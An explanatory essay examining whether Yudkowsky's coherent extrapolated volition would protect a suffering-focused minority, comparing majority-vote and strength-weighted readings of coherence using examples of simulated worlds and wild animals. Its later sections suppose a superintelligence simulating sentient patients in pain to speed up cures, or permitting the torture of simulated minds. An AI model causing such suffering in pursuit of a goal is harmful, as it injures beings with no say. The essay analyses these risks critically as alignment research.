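# Minority concern about suffering and the coherence requirement of coherent extrapolated volition

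## What are coherent extrapolated volition and suffering-focused values?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The machine would do what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and understood themselves better, wherever those wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

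Suffering-focused values are moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. The people who hold them may well be a minority, and any minority has some reason to worry about a goal that depends on agreement.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A follows his instruction without helping him get what he wants. Yudkowsky used the word "decision" for Fred's choice of box A and "volition" for the sense in which he wants box B.

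Working out a person's volition means predicting what a better-placed version of that person would choose. In the case of the boxes, the prediction only has to give Fred one extra fact, and the informed Fred is so like the real one that hardly anyone would notice the change. Another of Yudkowsky's cases requires a larger change to Fred. He has decided to kill a man named Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people. Suppose a machine inspected Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve and made up the explanation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. Yudkowsky held that Fred's volition excludes the killing, because a Fred who had grown as he hopes to would be horrified by it.

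An extrapolated volition is what a person would want with more knowledge, more thought and better self-knowledge. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists much the same ingredients: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and having a clearer view of oneself and some added self-control. Each of these starts from the mind the person already has. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky considered extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred, and decided against it. He argued that preferring compassion is itself a human judgement, which the extrapolation should take from the people who make it. A person's concern about suffering may therefore grow under extrapolation, but the designers do not put it there.

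He did not want people to treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because humans extrapolate badly and strongly tend to interfere with other people "for their own good".

### From one person to humanity

To extend the idea from Fred to everyone, Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating all of humankind and looking for where the results converge. The extrapolation would include people's influence on each other, because he wanted the wishes of people who "had grown up farther together". A person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from one who had argued with, befriended and learned from others.

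The machine would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. For now, this can mean that they agree strongly and clearly, counting both how many people want something and how much they want it. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, however far their wishes are extrapolated, would want a superintelligence not to turn them into paperclips (a stock example of a powerful machine pursuing a pointless goal), but they might never agree about pizza toppings. A machine following CEV would therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips, but would not interfere with their choice of toppings.

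Yudkowsky thought it would be a bad idea to start by extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish, though this may seem safer and could be a good eventual outcome. Separate wishes need rules about how they interact and who counts as an individual. If the programmers fixed those rules at the outset, no one could later revise them. A collective procedure could still decide to hand control back to individuals, whereas a system of individual wishes has no way to make a collective decision. He acknowledged that the collective approach risks a tyranny of the extrapolated majority.

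### Why a procedure and not a list

Yudkowsky had several objections to the common first idea of giving a superintelligence good principles, and the simplest is that any list leaves things out. He sketched human motivation as a sum of components, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) + ..., where x is a possible outcome and each component is one of the hundreds of things people care about, though he added that human psychology does not really run on such functions. Even if programmers copied the first ten components into a machine without error, it would totally disregard all the others. His example was *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty. The example bears directly on proposals to give a superintelligence a principle of preventing suffering, because the robots have that principle and little else.

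Lists also preserve the errors of the people who write them. In an example from Arbital, if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own ideals, they would have told it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. People today may not be wiser than the Greeks in every respect, and Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that could identify modern practices that would horrify us if we were better informed. He gave keeping chimpanzees in cages as one possible example.

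He also argued that, in fairness, programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He imagined terrorists skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He could hardly tell them to adopt his values, but as general advice he could tell them to distrust their present convictions and consult the extrapolated wishes of the whole world. He thought he had to follow the same advice himself.

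Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to rights. He expected humanity's extrapolated wishes to produce a bill of rights "ruling out deadly darknesses", but he refused to write one into the starting procedure, guessing that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. For the same reason he described CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking humanity what system it wants, which might then replace itself with something very different. Leaving such rules out protects a suffering-focused minority from a built-in rule that ignores suffering, but it also means that nobody can build in a rule against severe suffering without giving up part of what made the procedure attractive.

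### A proposal, and not one for a first attempt

Nobody has built a system that follows CEV. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes the aim but not the engineering. In it he warned "Don't try this at home" and said he might scrap the whole idea the following year. He kept it, with heavy qualifications. On Arbital he presented CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence for people who are extremely confident that they can give it a very complicated goal. He wrote that a project's first advanced AI should have a much narrower job, and that CEV might be something the project's members could agree on for their second. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he wrote more bluntly that a system of this kind is "far out of reach for our first try at AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

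CEV has the same status in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. *Aligned to whom?* mentions CEV as a proposal for being fair to everyone with an interest in the outcome, and says people could argue endlessly over its principles and details once they knew how to aim a superintelligence at all. The treatment of minorities is one of those principles. It concerns whether the goal would be good if the machine pursued it exactly as intended, so technical success would not settle it.

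### The range of suffering-focused values

In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) describe a family of views that give the reduction of suffering a "foremost priority", usually focusing on severe suffering rather than everyday discomfort. They find no clear boundary around the family. The views differ in how much priority they give to suffering and in what other considerations they allow.

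Strong negative utilitarianism, at one end of the range, says that people should minimise suffering, or ill-being more broadly, and that nothing else matters. Knutsson and Vinding quote a well-known objection by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. He considered a choice between a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, and no world at all. On this view, no world at all is better, since a toothache is more suffering than none. Hurka called this absurd.

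Other views give priority only to extreme suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, illustrates the intuition behind them in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) with a choice between dying painlessly now and living through a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Someone who refuses the second option seems to think that, at least in their own life, no amount of happiness makes up for torture. The organisation grants that some people would accept it, but replies that accepting it for oneself does not settle whether one may impose the torture on somebody else, who gets none of the bliss. The philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, whom Knutsson and Vinding cite, turned a similar thought into a strict rule: it is never acceptable to benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if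 doing so means another person's death, degradation or unbearable suffering.

People with milder, pluralist views also care about happiness, freedom, justice, knowledge or love, but give extra weight to suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which many people would share their priorities. A traveller can fly to an inhabited planet and relieve 1,000 miserable beings, or fly to an empty one and create 1,000,000 happy beings. Someone can think creating the happy beings is worthwhile and still choose to relieve the miserable ones if there is time for only one trip.

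Hurka's example shows how far apart these positions are. A strong negative utilitarian would prefer no world at all to one with billions of happy people and a toothache. A view that prioritizes only extreme suffering gives the toothache no special weight, and a pluralist will say that the happiness of billions easily outweighs it. If the toothache is replaced with a year of torture, the strong negative utilitarian still prefers no world, and those who hold that nothing can make up for torture now agree. The pluralist's answer depends on how much extra weight suffering gets.

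Most suffering-focused views are pluralistic, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, so people who hold them typically want other things from the future too. These views generally don't recommend destroying the world to end suffering, though critics often claim they do. Knutsson and Vinding point out that many of them include rights and duties that forbid killing, or count death as a harm in itself. A suffering-focused minority in CEV would thus contain people with quite different demands, including some who could accept a flourishing future with a little pain in it and a few who could not.

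### Where the two meet

A superintelligence that carried out humanity's wishes could determine how much suffering exists for a very long time. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which they called suffering risks or s-risks, are comparable in severity and probability to human extinction. They thought a superintelligence could cause these outcomes or help prevent them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes between suffering that somebody intends, suffering that is a side effect of some large project, and suffering that occurs with no agent involved, as in nature.

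Many of the possible victims would have no say. According to Arbital, the extrapolation base (the set of beings whose wishes the procedure extrapolates and counts) consists of the human beings now alive. It leaves out other mammals and artificial minds that do not yet exist. Yudkowsky excluded mammals partly because people might be wrong about their moral importance, and if concern for them is right, the humans in the base will come to it on reflection and act on it. He also feared that the extrapolated wishes of animals might be very strange. And animals, unlike people, will not withdraw their political support from a project that excludes them.

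A being can matter without having a vote. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an answer on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors. But under CEV, a being outside the base gets only as much protection as the people inside it want to give. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that if most people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might approve a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. The rule would harm no voters except those who cared about the victims, and he called the outcome "a real possibility".

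His example assumes a rather nasty majority, but an indifferent one is enough to raise the problem. Suppose people in some future society run detailed simulated worlds for entertainment. Ninety-five out of every hundred people get a small pleasure from this, about as much as from a good film. The simulated inhabitants are conscious, and some of them suffer as badly as any torture victim. The ninety-five wish them no harm, but even with full knowledge and long thought, they have little or no preference about whether this suffering occurs. The other five hold suffering-focused values, and stopping it matters more to them than nearly anything else the superintelligence could do. Humanity as a whole does not agree that the practice should end, so a machine that acts only on agreement might let it continue.

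## Does coherence mean majority rule?

Whether the machine would let those simulated worlds keep running depends on what counts as agreement. If coherence is a majority vote, the ninety-five outvote the five who care about the victims. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that coherence is not a simple majority vote and also depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

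This could reassure a small group with an intense concern. But Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rules behind it a few pages later, and elsewhere in the essay he wrote as though majorities decide.

### Spread, muddle and distance

The machine has to predict people's extrapolated volitions, and it can predict some with more certainty than others. Yudkowsky described this with three quantities, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace once he had worked out more of the theory.

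Spread is unpredictability. A prediction has spread if, for example, the machine can give only a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, rather than a definite yes or no. The spread may come from quantum randomness, unknown facts or calculations too long to finish. People's hopes for themselves can increase it, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become leaves many later choices open. Those hopes can also reduce it. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were the nicer person they hope to be.

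Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. For example, someone's volition about bananas is muddled if they would not want a banana after getting one, but would complain indignantly if they didn't get one.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to them, but only after long education and argument. Fred's wish not to kill Steve is an example. At a long distance, they would find the volition incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

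Members of a suffering-focused minority could differ widely on these measures. A woman who has always opposed torture, and would still oppose it however long she thought about it, has a wish that is predictable, consistent and close to her present self. Her brother might come to care about simulated minds only after decades of argument, so his concern is much more distant. If he also wanted to keep watching the worlds in which those minds suffer, his concern would be muddled too.

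### Numbers, strength and clarity

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the matter, provided that strong disagreement does not counter it. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they support their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". It decreases as more people actively disagree, though muddled opponents reduce it less than clear ones. Because settled philosophy counts as well as emotion, someone who has calmly concluded that nothing can make up for torture doesn't have to feel constant horror for her view to carry weight.

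He gave no formula for combining these factors. A simple guess is to multiply the number of people by the strength of their wish and by its clarity, scoring both from 0 to 1. With scores invented for illustration, his two groups might compare like this:

- The 60%, with a weak and muddled preference: 60 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3
- The 10%, with a strong and clear preference: 10 × 1 × 1 = 10

The smaller group outweighs one six times its size. The remaining 30% have no preference in this illustration and add nothing to either side.

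Other scores would reverse the result. If the strength of the majority's wish is 0.35 instead of 0.1, its total rises to 10.5 and it wins, even though its wish is still muddled. If the majority is perfectly clear about what it wants, a strength of 0.17 is enough. The formula matters too. Someone who thinks intense wishes should count for more than mild ones, but not in full proportion, might use the square root of strength, which gives the majority about 9.5 against the minority's 10. All of these results are compatible with the essay's claim, which is only that the smaller group "might" prevail.

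When the 10% prevail, they counter the 60%, meaning that the machine does not act on what the 60% want. Yudkowsky did not add that it would then do what the 10% want, and his definition gives some reason to doubt it, since it calls for agreement between many volitions. He also wrote that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. So the example supports a minority's power to block the majority's plans, but not, without further argument, a power to impose its own.

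The outcome also depends heavily on how the machine treats people who have no preference. The 2004 rules refer to people who *actively* agree or disagree, and an indifferent person does neither. If the ninety-five lost their small pleasure in the simulated worlds and had no view at all, they would not block a ban, and the five might get one if five people in a hundred count as "many". But the definition can also be read to mean that the machine looks for things most people positively want, in which case ninety-five indifferent people would be enough to prevent the ban.

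### Why "no" needs less agreement than "yes"

When wishes cohere, the machine acts on them, which Yudkowsky called "influence". He wanted the agreement required to depend on what the machine would do with it. Ruling out a narrow set of possible futures should need less consensus than steering humanity into a narrow set, because it takes less influence. For example, the machine should need less agreement to prevent one particular disaster, which leaves people free to do almost anything else, than to choose a way of life for everybody.

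Distance also matters less for a prohibition than for a positive instruction. In Yudkowsky's example, our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for no reason anyone alive could understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. In general, distance, muddle and spread should weaken "do this" faster than they weaken "don't do that". He wanted the first procedure to be cautious about saying yes and to "listen carefully" for no.

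Coherent extrapolated volition requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. This seems to favour people with suffering-focused values, who mainly want something prevented, over people who want to build a particular paradise. If concern for minds that run on computers looks strange today, the machine should still give it some weight as a warning, even where it would dismiss an equally strange ambition.

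The asymmetry helps people with moderate or specific demands more than those with sweeping ones. A ban on torturing simulated people excludes fairly few futures, since people could still have nearly everything else they want. A ban on all severe suffering excludes many more, perhaps including every future with wild animals or with people free to take serious risks. A strong negative utilitarian who would prefer an empty universe is asking for about the narrowest set of futures there is, and would need the most agreement.

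It also matters who causes the suffering. If the ninety-five want the machine to build and run their simulated worlds, the five only have to object strongly enough to spoil the coherence of that wish. If the ninety-five run the worlds themselves, the five need the machine to stop them. Prevention should need less agreement than a positive project, but it still needs some. The ninety-five would now be the ones objecting, and they would benefit from the principle that coherence is easier to counter than to create. A machine that is reluctant to inflict suffering on a majority's behalf may, for much the same reason, be reluctant to stop a majority from inflicting it themselves.

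### Rules that a strong win could rewrite

These rules soon stopped being firm parts of the proposal. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky realised that he had been describing both the first procedure and a pleasant world people might choose to live in, which he called a "Nice Place to Live", without separating the two. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the pleasant world, and they became "auxiliary dynamics", optional additions that humanity's extrapolated wishes could adopt later. They might still appear in the first procedure, but only if they didn't make it too hard to change.

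As with the bill of rights, he feared that programmers would get such additions wrong, and he was particularly worried about a requirement to compromise. He favoured compromise on ordinary rules but opposed it for rules about making rules, such as the requirement itself. If every large change needed unrealistic unanimity, humanity could remain stuck with whatever the programmers first wrote. People could hardly abolish the requirement if they had to compromise on how to abolish it. So he thought a "sufficiently strong win" might need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely.

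This weakens the reassurance considerably. The five might block some plan under the original rules, but a large majority could then replace those rules with ones that don't let the five block anything. Yudkowsky did not specify how large the majority would have to be. When he discussed how accurate the machine's predictions must be, he imagined it being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, and said that this might suffice for writing the successor procedure. He wasn't proposing a threshold, but he evidently did not think agreement of about 80% was obviously too low. A suffering-focused group of 5% could fall entirely within the remaining 20% or so.

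In his defence, if the first procedure turned out to neglect simulated minds, a coalition that wanted to protect them would also need some way to win. He also left both versions in the finished essay to show that he was still working on the question, but a minority can't rely on a protection that he treats as optional.

### The language of voting

In several other passages Yudkowsky wrote in terms of votes. When one correspondent worried that CEV might override people's rights, Yudkowsky replied that the unease came from seeing CEV turn an inalienable right into a majority vote. He accepted that if most of extrapolated humanity did not recognise the right, "the extrapolated majority might win". Another correspondent suggested that a rare group's vision might be better than the collective one. Yudkowsky answered that he strongly disliked the idea of giving wiser and kinder people more weight,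 and that the first procedure could do so only after extrapolated volitions had decided by majority vote how to judge wisdom and kindness. He also left it to "the majority volition" to decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens.

A strict majority rule would be very bad for the five. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) provides the clearest contrast with weighing wishes by strength. It considers AIs that apply the Condorcet criterion, a standard from voting theory, to the wishes of billions of extrapolated people. The criterion requires the AI to choose any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything, their favorite option beats each alternative by at least 51% to 49%, so the AI chooses it even if the 51% barely care and the 49% are desperate.

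Yudkowsky probably did not have anything so strict in mind. When he explained the term "coherence", he denied that it meant a simple majority vote. He mostly referred to votes in replies to objections, where "majority" may loosely mean the side with more support. He also wrote that the extrapolation might or might not end up resembling individual volitions voting, which would be an odd thing to write if voting were the basic mechanism.

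He did, however, expect CEV to give way to direct voting once people were wise enough that their actual decisions no longer clashed badly with their volitions. An ordinary ballot gives a voter who hardly cares the same weight as one who cares about nothing else. He did not say what kind of ballot he meant, so even if CEV counts strength of feeling, a minority has no assurance that the later voting would.

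### What the Arbital version changes

The later account on Arbital seems at its opening to move towards majority rule, because the machine acts to whatever extent "most existing humans", once extrapolated, would want the same things. The account does not use the concepts of spread, muddle and distance, and it has no explicit rule that "no" needs less agreement than "yes".

Further down, though, Yudkowsky writes that CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote", and that a few people with a strong preference might balance many with a weak one. He refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, in which a party can use much of its limited influence on the question it cares about most. He then makes a stronger claim than any in the 2004 essay. He argues that an animal-rights activist should not need to seize control of the machine to make sure it protects animals. Most of humanity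 would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposes it "should be decisive in preventing it".

In the 2004 example, the smaller group blocks what the larger group wants. In Arbital's discussion of whether animals should have their own wishes extrapolated, the smaller group obtains protection for third parties, which is what the five want for the people inside the simulated worlds. Yudkowsky assumes that animals will be safe if a minority strongly wants it and nobody else cares. The only point he treats as open to dispute is what the minority must give up in return, and he thinks it reasonable that it should give up some of its bargaining strength.

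The argument depends on the majority having little to gain. On the same page he concedes that if 90% of people got enough out of owning and hurting artificial people, they would override even a strong minority. The ninety-five, who get about as much pleasure as they would from a film, have more to gain than the indifferent public in the animal example but less than that 90%.

The later account also doesn't fix how much agreement is enough. Its opening standard is "most existing humans", but dead people would join the extrapolation only if a "supermajority" decided they should, and animals' wishes would count if "almost all of us" came to think they should. These phrases concern different decisions, and Yudkowsky may not have chosen them with much care. But somebody has to set the level before the machine first runs, because it can't use humanity's coherent wishes to find out how much agreement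 makes a wish coherent. 99% of people could agree to sacrifice the other 1% if the level is too low, and a few people who believe death is good for us could keep everybody else from a cure for ageing if it is too high.

### When wishes do not cohere

Yudkowsky repeated in 2008 that the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere. If people's values might settle on any of several positions, the AI should keep "satisficing avenues" (options that are good enough) open and not choose between them itself. He had likewise written in the 2004 essay that the procedure must not force people's wishes to cohere, and that humanity might turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense.

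That restraint works well for pizza toppings, but in the simulated worlds, one of the options the machine might leave open leads to someone else being tortured. If a split of ninety-five to five counts as a failure to cohere, the machine would not intervene to stop the torture, just as it would not intervene over toppings.

An example on Arbital points towards a more helpful way to handle disagreement. Two people want juice, but the person fetching it can bring only one kind. If no kind pleases them both, Yudkowsky suggests bringing one that one person likes and the other is "meh" about, and flipping a coin to decide whose preference to follow. One person's lack of enthusiasm is no reason to bring nothing. But the coin gives two individuals an equal chance, and it isn't clear what odds he would give five people against ninety-five.

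### Which readings protect the five?

The readings lead to different results in the two situations described earlier, in which the ninety-five either ask the machine to run their simulated worlds or run the worlds themselves.

| Reading of coherence | The ninety-five ask the machine to run the worlds | The ninety-five run the worlds, and the five ask the machine to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The worlds run | The worlds run |
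| Broad agreement needed before the machine does anything | The machine refuses, if a strong objection from 5% is enough to spoil agreement | The worlds run |
| Numbers weighed by strength and clarity | The machine refuses, if the five outweigh the ninety-five | The machine stops them, if the five outweigh the ninety-five |
| The 2004 rules, with a lower bar for "no" | The machine is likely to refuse | The machine may stop them, if the ban is narrow and the ninety-five care little |

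Weighing by strength and clarity fits most of what Yudkowsky wrote about coherence, and it is the only reading on which the five could straightforwardly win in both situations. Requiring broad agreement keeps the machine from becoming the torturer, but it does nothing for victims whose suffering other people cause. The result in every row also lasts only as long as the rules do. If a strong enough win lets the winning side rewrite the procedure, the five could have the worlds shut down, and the majority could later adopt new rules that allow those worlds again.

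## How could a minority's concern about suffering be lost?

The ninety-five who run simulated worlds cause suffering for their own entertainment. A superintelligence could also cause suffering while doing its own work, and a great deal of suffering that nobody arranged already exists, such as that of wild animals. What the five need from CEV depends on which of these kinds of suffering they want to prevent.

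### Stopping the machine, stopping people and changing nature

Suppose everyone wants cures for diseases, and the machine's quickest method is to simulate millions of patients in such detail that they feel their illnesses. The five only have to block this method, and under the 2004 rules a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes". If a painless method takes a week longer, the ninety-five have little reason to insist on the painful one. But the five will probably lose if it takes fifty years longer, because they would be opposing something that nearly everybody wants badly.

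An objection to suffering can also come too late, because the extrapolation itself might cause suffering. To predict what people would want, the machine has to model them, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person who can suffer. Yudkowsky thought the machine could probably avoid this, much as he could roughly imagine people without creating them. But he worried that a ban on sentient simulations might bias the predictions, or prevent the machine from working out what people would decide about certain moral questions, including what makes a simulation sentient. The programmers would have to decide for themselves whether to allow such simulations, because they can't consult humanity's extrapolated volition before running the extrapolation.

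If people cause the suffering, the five need a prohibition. Yudkowsky imagined that a world under CEV might have a small set of background rules that work like laws of nature rather than legal regulations. His example of such a rule in the present world is that people age, weaken and die. A ban on torture could take the same form, so that no computer would run a mind in agony. But enough people have to want the rule. Without it, anyone with a powerful computer can torture simulated people, and the ninety-five don't need to win a vote to keep it that way.

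To help wild animals, the five need the machine to intervene in nature. It might treat diseases, feed starving animals or change how predators live. Some of the ninety-five may have no opinion about this, but others may love wild nature as it is and object. The same rule that helps a minority block the machine's projects would then help these nature lovers block the intervention. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give human civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future to them, and remaking the lives of wild animals goes well beyond that.

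On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that disagreement within a group is no excuse for refusing to help it, since one could at least give the starving members pizza with a topping they like. This argument doesn't cover starving animals, because they aren't in the group whose wishes the machine is meant to satisfy.

### Losing to a selfish majority

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky considered the objection that most other people are too rotten for their extrapolated wishes to be any better. He replied that the standard that makes them seem rotten also comes from a human mind, so if a person imagines a horrible future and thinks "yuck", the extrapolation should follow that reaction. He guessed that most people wish they were better than they are, but admitted that he was relying only on intuition and called the reasoning worthless.

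He then supposed that only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice if the machine extrapolated them. That might be enough to explain all the famous acts of kindness. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting themselves into hell. But they might still pass the rule that lets anyone with computing power create and torture innocent minds, since only the 20% would mind.

Yudkowsky had written earlier in the essay that a strong preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak one held by 60%, so it is not obvious why a horrified 20% should lose. He may have been thinking of an ordinary vote. Or the 80% may care a great deal about being free to use their own computers, a freedom that includes permission to torture. A rule that banned only torture would then give them nearly all they want, and the 20% could accept it. The outcome would depend on whether the procedure looks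 for such a rule, which Yudkowsky does not discuss.

His later version, the "selfish bastards" problem on Arbital, rules out this way out. He stipulates that 90% of people are selfish at the core, so that any reasonable extrapolation would find them content to create artificial people and hurt them. They would cheerfully vote to legalize owning such people as slaves, provided they personally were among the owners. They would also enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that their gains would outweigh the objections of the other 10%, even under a procedure that accounts for strength of preference. No harmless substitute would satisfy them, because they want power over other people.

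The ninety-five are less selfish than this and would presumably be just as happy with equally entertaining worlds in which nobody suffered. They can still defeat the five if many small pleasures add up to more than a few intense objections.

### Losing to people who also care

The majority might even agree with the five that suffering is terrible. Sotala and Gloor argued that nearly all plausible value systems give people a reason to avoid astronomical suffering, but they expected people to disagree about how much they should give up to avoid it.

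They described three outcomes. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population suffers horribly, and the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", more people at some time live mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

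A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, would like to avoid all of these. But Sotala and Gloor thought that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering, or a period of net suffering, if that were the only way to create an even larger amount of happiness. Classical utilitarians would refuse an outcome under all circumstances only if suffering outweighed happiness over the whole of history.

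Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. Suppose one in a million of those minds lived in torment and the rest were happy. There would then be 10^19 tormented minds, far more than the number of humans who have ever lived. A classical utilitarian could still approve of this future because of the happy minds, but someone who believes that nothing can make up for torture could not.

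If extrapolated humanity contained many people of both sorts, their wishes would cohere on rejecting a future with more misery than happiness overall, but not on anything much stricter. A machine that acts only on agreement would therefore enforce a weak form of the minority's concern and leave out the demand that distinguishes it from everyone else's.

Sotala and Gloor recommended looking for measures that reduce either the risk of extinction or the risk of astronomical suffering without increasing the other, since everyone would have a reason to support them. Such measures should also attract broad agreement under CEV. The minority's concern could still be lost where preventing suffering means giving up some happiness.

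### Losing by deadlock

If people's wishes fail to cohere on a question, Arbital's advice is that the machine should ignore that question. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect fewer such failures than present politics would suggest. Some people disagree because they have their facts wrong or have reasoned badly, and others act on impulses they would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone, add up like "the photons in a laser".

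This is encouraging for people whose concern for suffering comes from universal compassion. But indifference doesn't cancel out as opposing hatreds do, so ninety-five indifferent people add nothing. Compassionate people can also want incompatible things. Suppose 40% of extrapolated humanity thinks the suffering of wild animals is a disaster. Some of them want to treat sick animals, some want fewer wild animals to be born, and some think humans have no right to interfere. Another 20% love wilderness and want it left alone, and the remaining 40% have no opinion. Every plan has determined opponents and none has many supporters, so the animals continue to suffer even though 40% of people think this is a disaster.

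Yudkowsky wanted failures to be safe. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to predict, a young machine should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He also pointed out that until someone irrevocably starts the machine, people can always say "no" and humanity will be no worse off than before. That is a good reason to let a doubtful project fail, but it is less reassuring for anyone who was already suffering, since their situation would not have improved.

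### Losing the right to object

In the 80/20 case, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that the selfish majority would go beyond one bad rule and rewrite the procedure to include only its own members. It might also make sure that the nice 20% grew up to be selfish.

Being removed from the extrapolation base, or having its values changed by the majority, would be worse for the minority than losing an ordinary decision. People who lose a vote on simulated worlds can object to the next proposal and perhaps persuade somebody. If the majority removed them from the extrapolation base, the machine would ignore their objections. If the majority changed their values instead, they would stop objecting, and a machine that consulted everyone afterwards would find complete agreement.

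A majority could also make its choices permanent. Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to begin with irreversible steps, but he left humanity free to take them later. He thought people might bind every future system to the bill of rights he expected them to adopt, so that it would hold even if they later changed their minds. Simulated people would be much safer if that bill covered them. But a majority could use the same power to guarantee forever that people may do whatever they like with their own computers.

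Extrapolated humanity might decide to give simulated people a vote, which they would surely use against their own torture. But the existing voters would make that decision, and the ninety-five would put their entertainment at risk by agreeing.

### Why Yudkowsky would not build in rights

The programmers could try to prevent all this by building a single right into the machine from the start, such as every conscious being's right not to be tortured. Yudkowsky rejected this approach most explicitly in an exchange with Christian Rovner, who was uncomfortable that CEV did not rule out the 80/20 case.

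Yudkowsky began by asking how the machine would know what the right is. It cannot find inalienable rights written into the universe, so it has to learn about them from the people who believe in them. If most people, even after extrapolation, don't believe in a right, building it in imposes a minority's belief on everybody else. He asked whether Rovner would want to live under a right that only a small minority recognised, if Rovner did not recognise it himself.

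Rovner answered that he wanted minorities to have power only over themselves, and that libertarians like him do not impose anything on others. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who makes libertarianism the rule for the whole species is imposing it. In his view, either humanity determines the outcome or the programmers do, and programmers who write a bill of rights have taken over the world, even if they mean well. He thought the terrorists he had imagined would immediately tell him the same thing.

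He also feared that the programmers would get some rights wrong. And the extrapolation might lead to a kinder humanity without any help, in which case the programmers would have needlessly overridden people's self-determination, using "lesser intelligence and lesser niceness" than the people they overrode had.

He accepted the awkward consequence that, once humanity had adopted its rights, most people would say the first procedure should never have left those rights to a vote. The only remedy he allowed the programmers was to refuse to go ahead, possibly on the advice of a "Last Judge" who inspects the outcome. They could not steer the machine toward a different outcome.

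### Are the victims owed fairness too?

Rovner was defending people who want to be left alone. Being left alone would not protect the simulated people, because other people control the computers they live on. Yudkowsky does not mention the simulated people when he presents the choice between rule by humanity and rule by the programmers.

Yudkowsky had seen the problem by the time he wrote about the selfish 90% on Arbital. The usual reason to give everyone a vote is fairness, but he objects on the minority's behalf that fairness can't settle the matter, because the artificial people are owed it too. He also rejects other reasons for handing over control. The sponsors can't be afraid of losing the 90%'s support, because in his scenario the 90% never gave it. They also can't be deferring to a wiser process, because this one isn't wiser by their own standards. He proposes a check by the project's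 contributors rather than a built-in right.

Somebody chose to count only living humans, which is a strong objection to the claim that a programmer who leaves rights out is staying neutral. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that a decision to leave things to humanity "is still a decision". He also did not believe that people are entitled to help with whatever they coherently want. He told another correspondent that he would refuse to help with certain things and thought CEV should refuse too, though he called this one person's opinion. If the programmers rejected CEV's result, he would let them try again with a different starting point, such as an idealised human with "an initial push toward altruism", as long as they made no more than about three attempts. If programmers may choose a more altruistic starting point, it is hard to see why forbidding torture would count as taking over the world.

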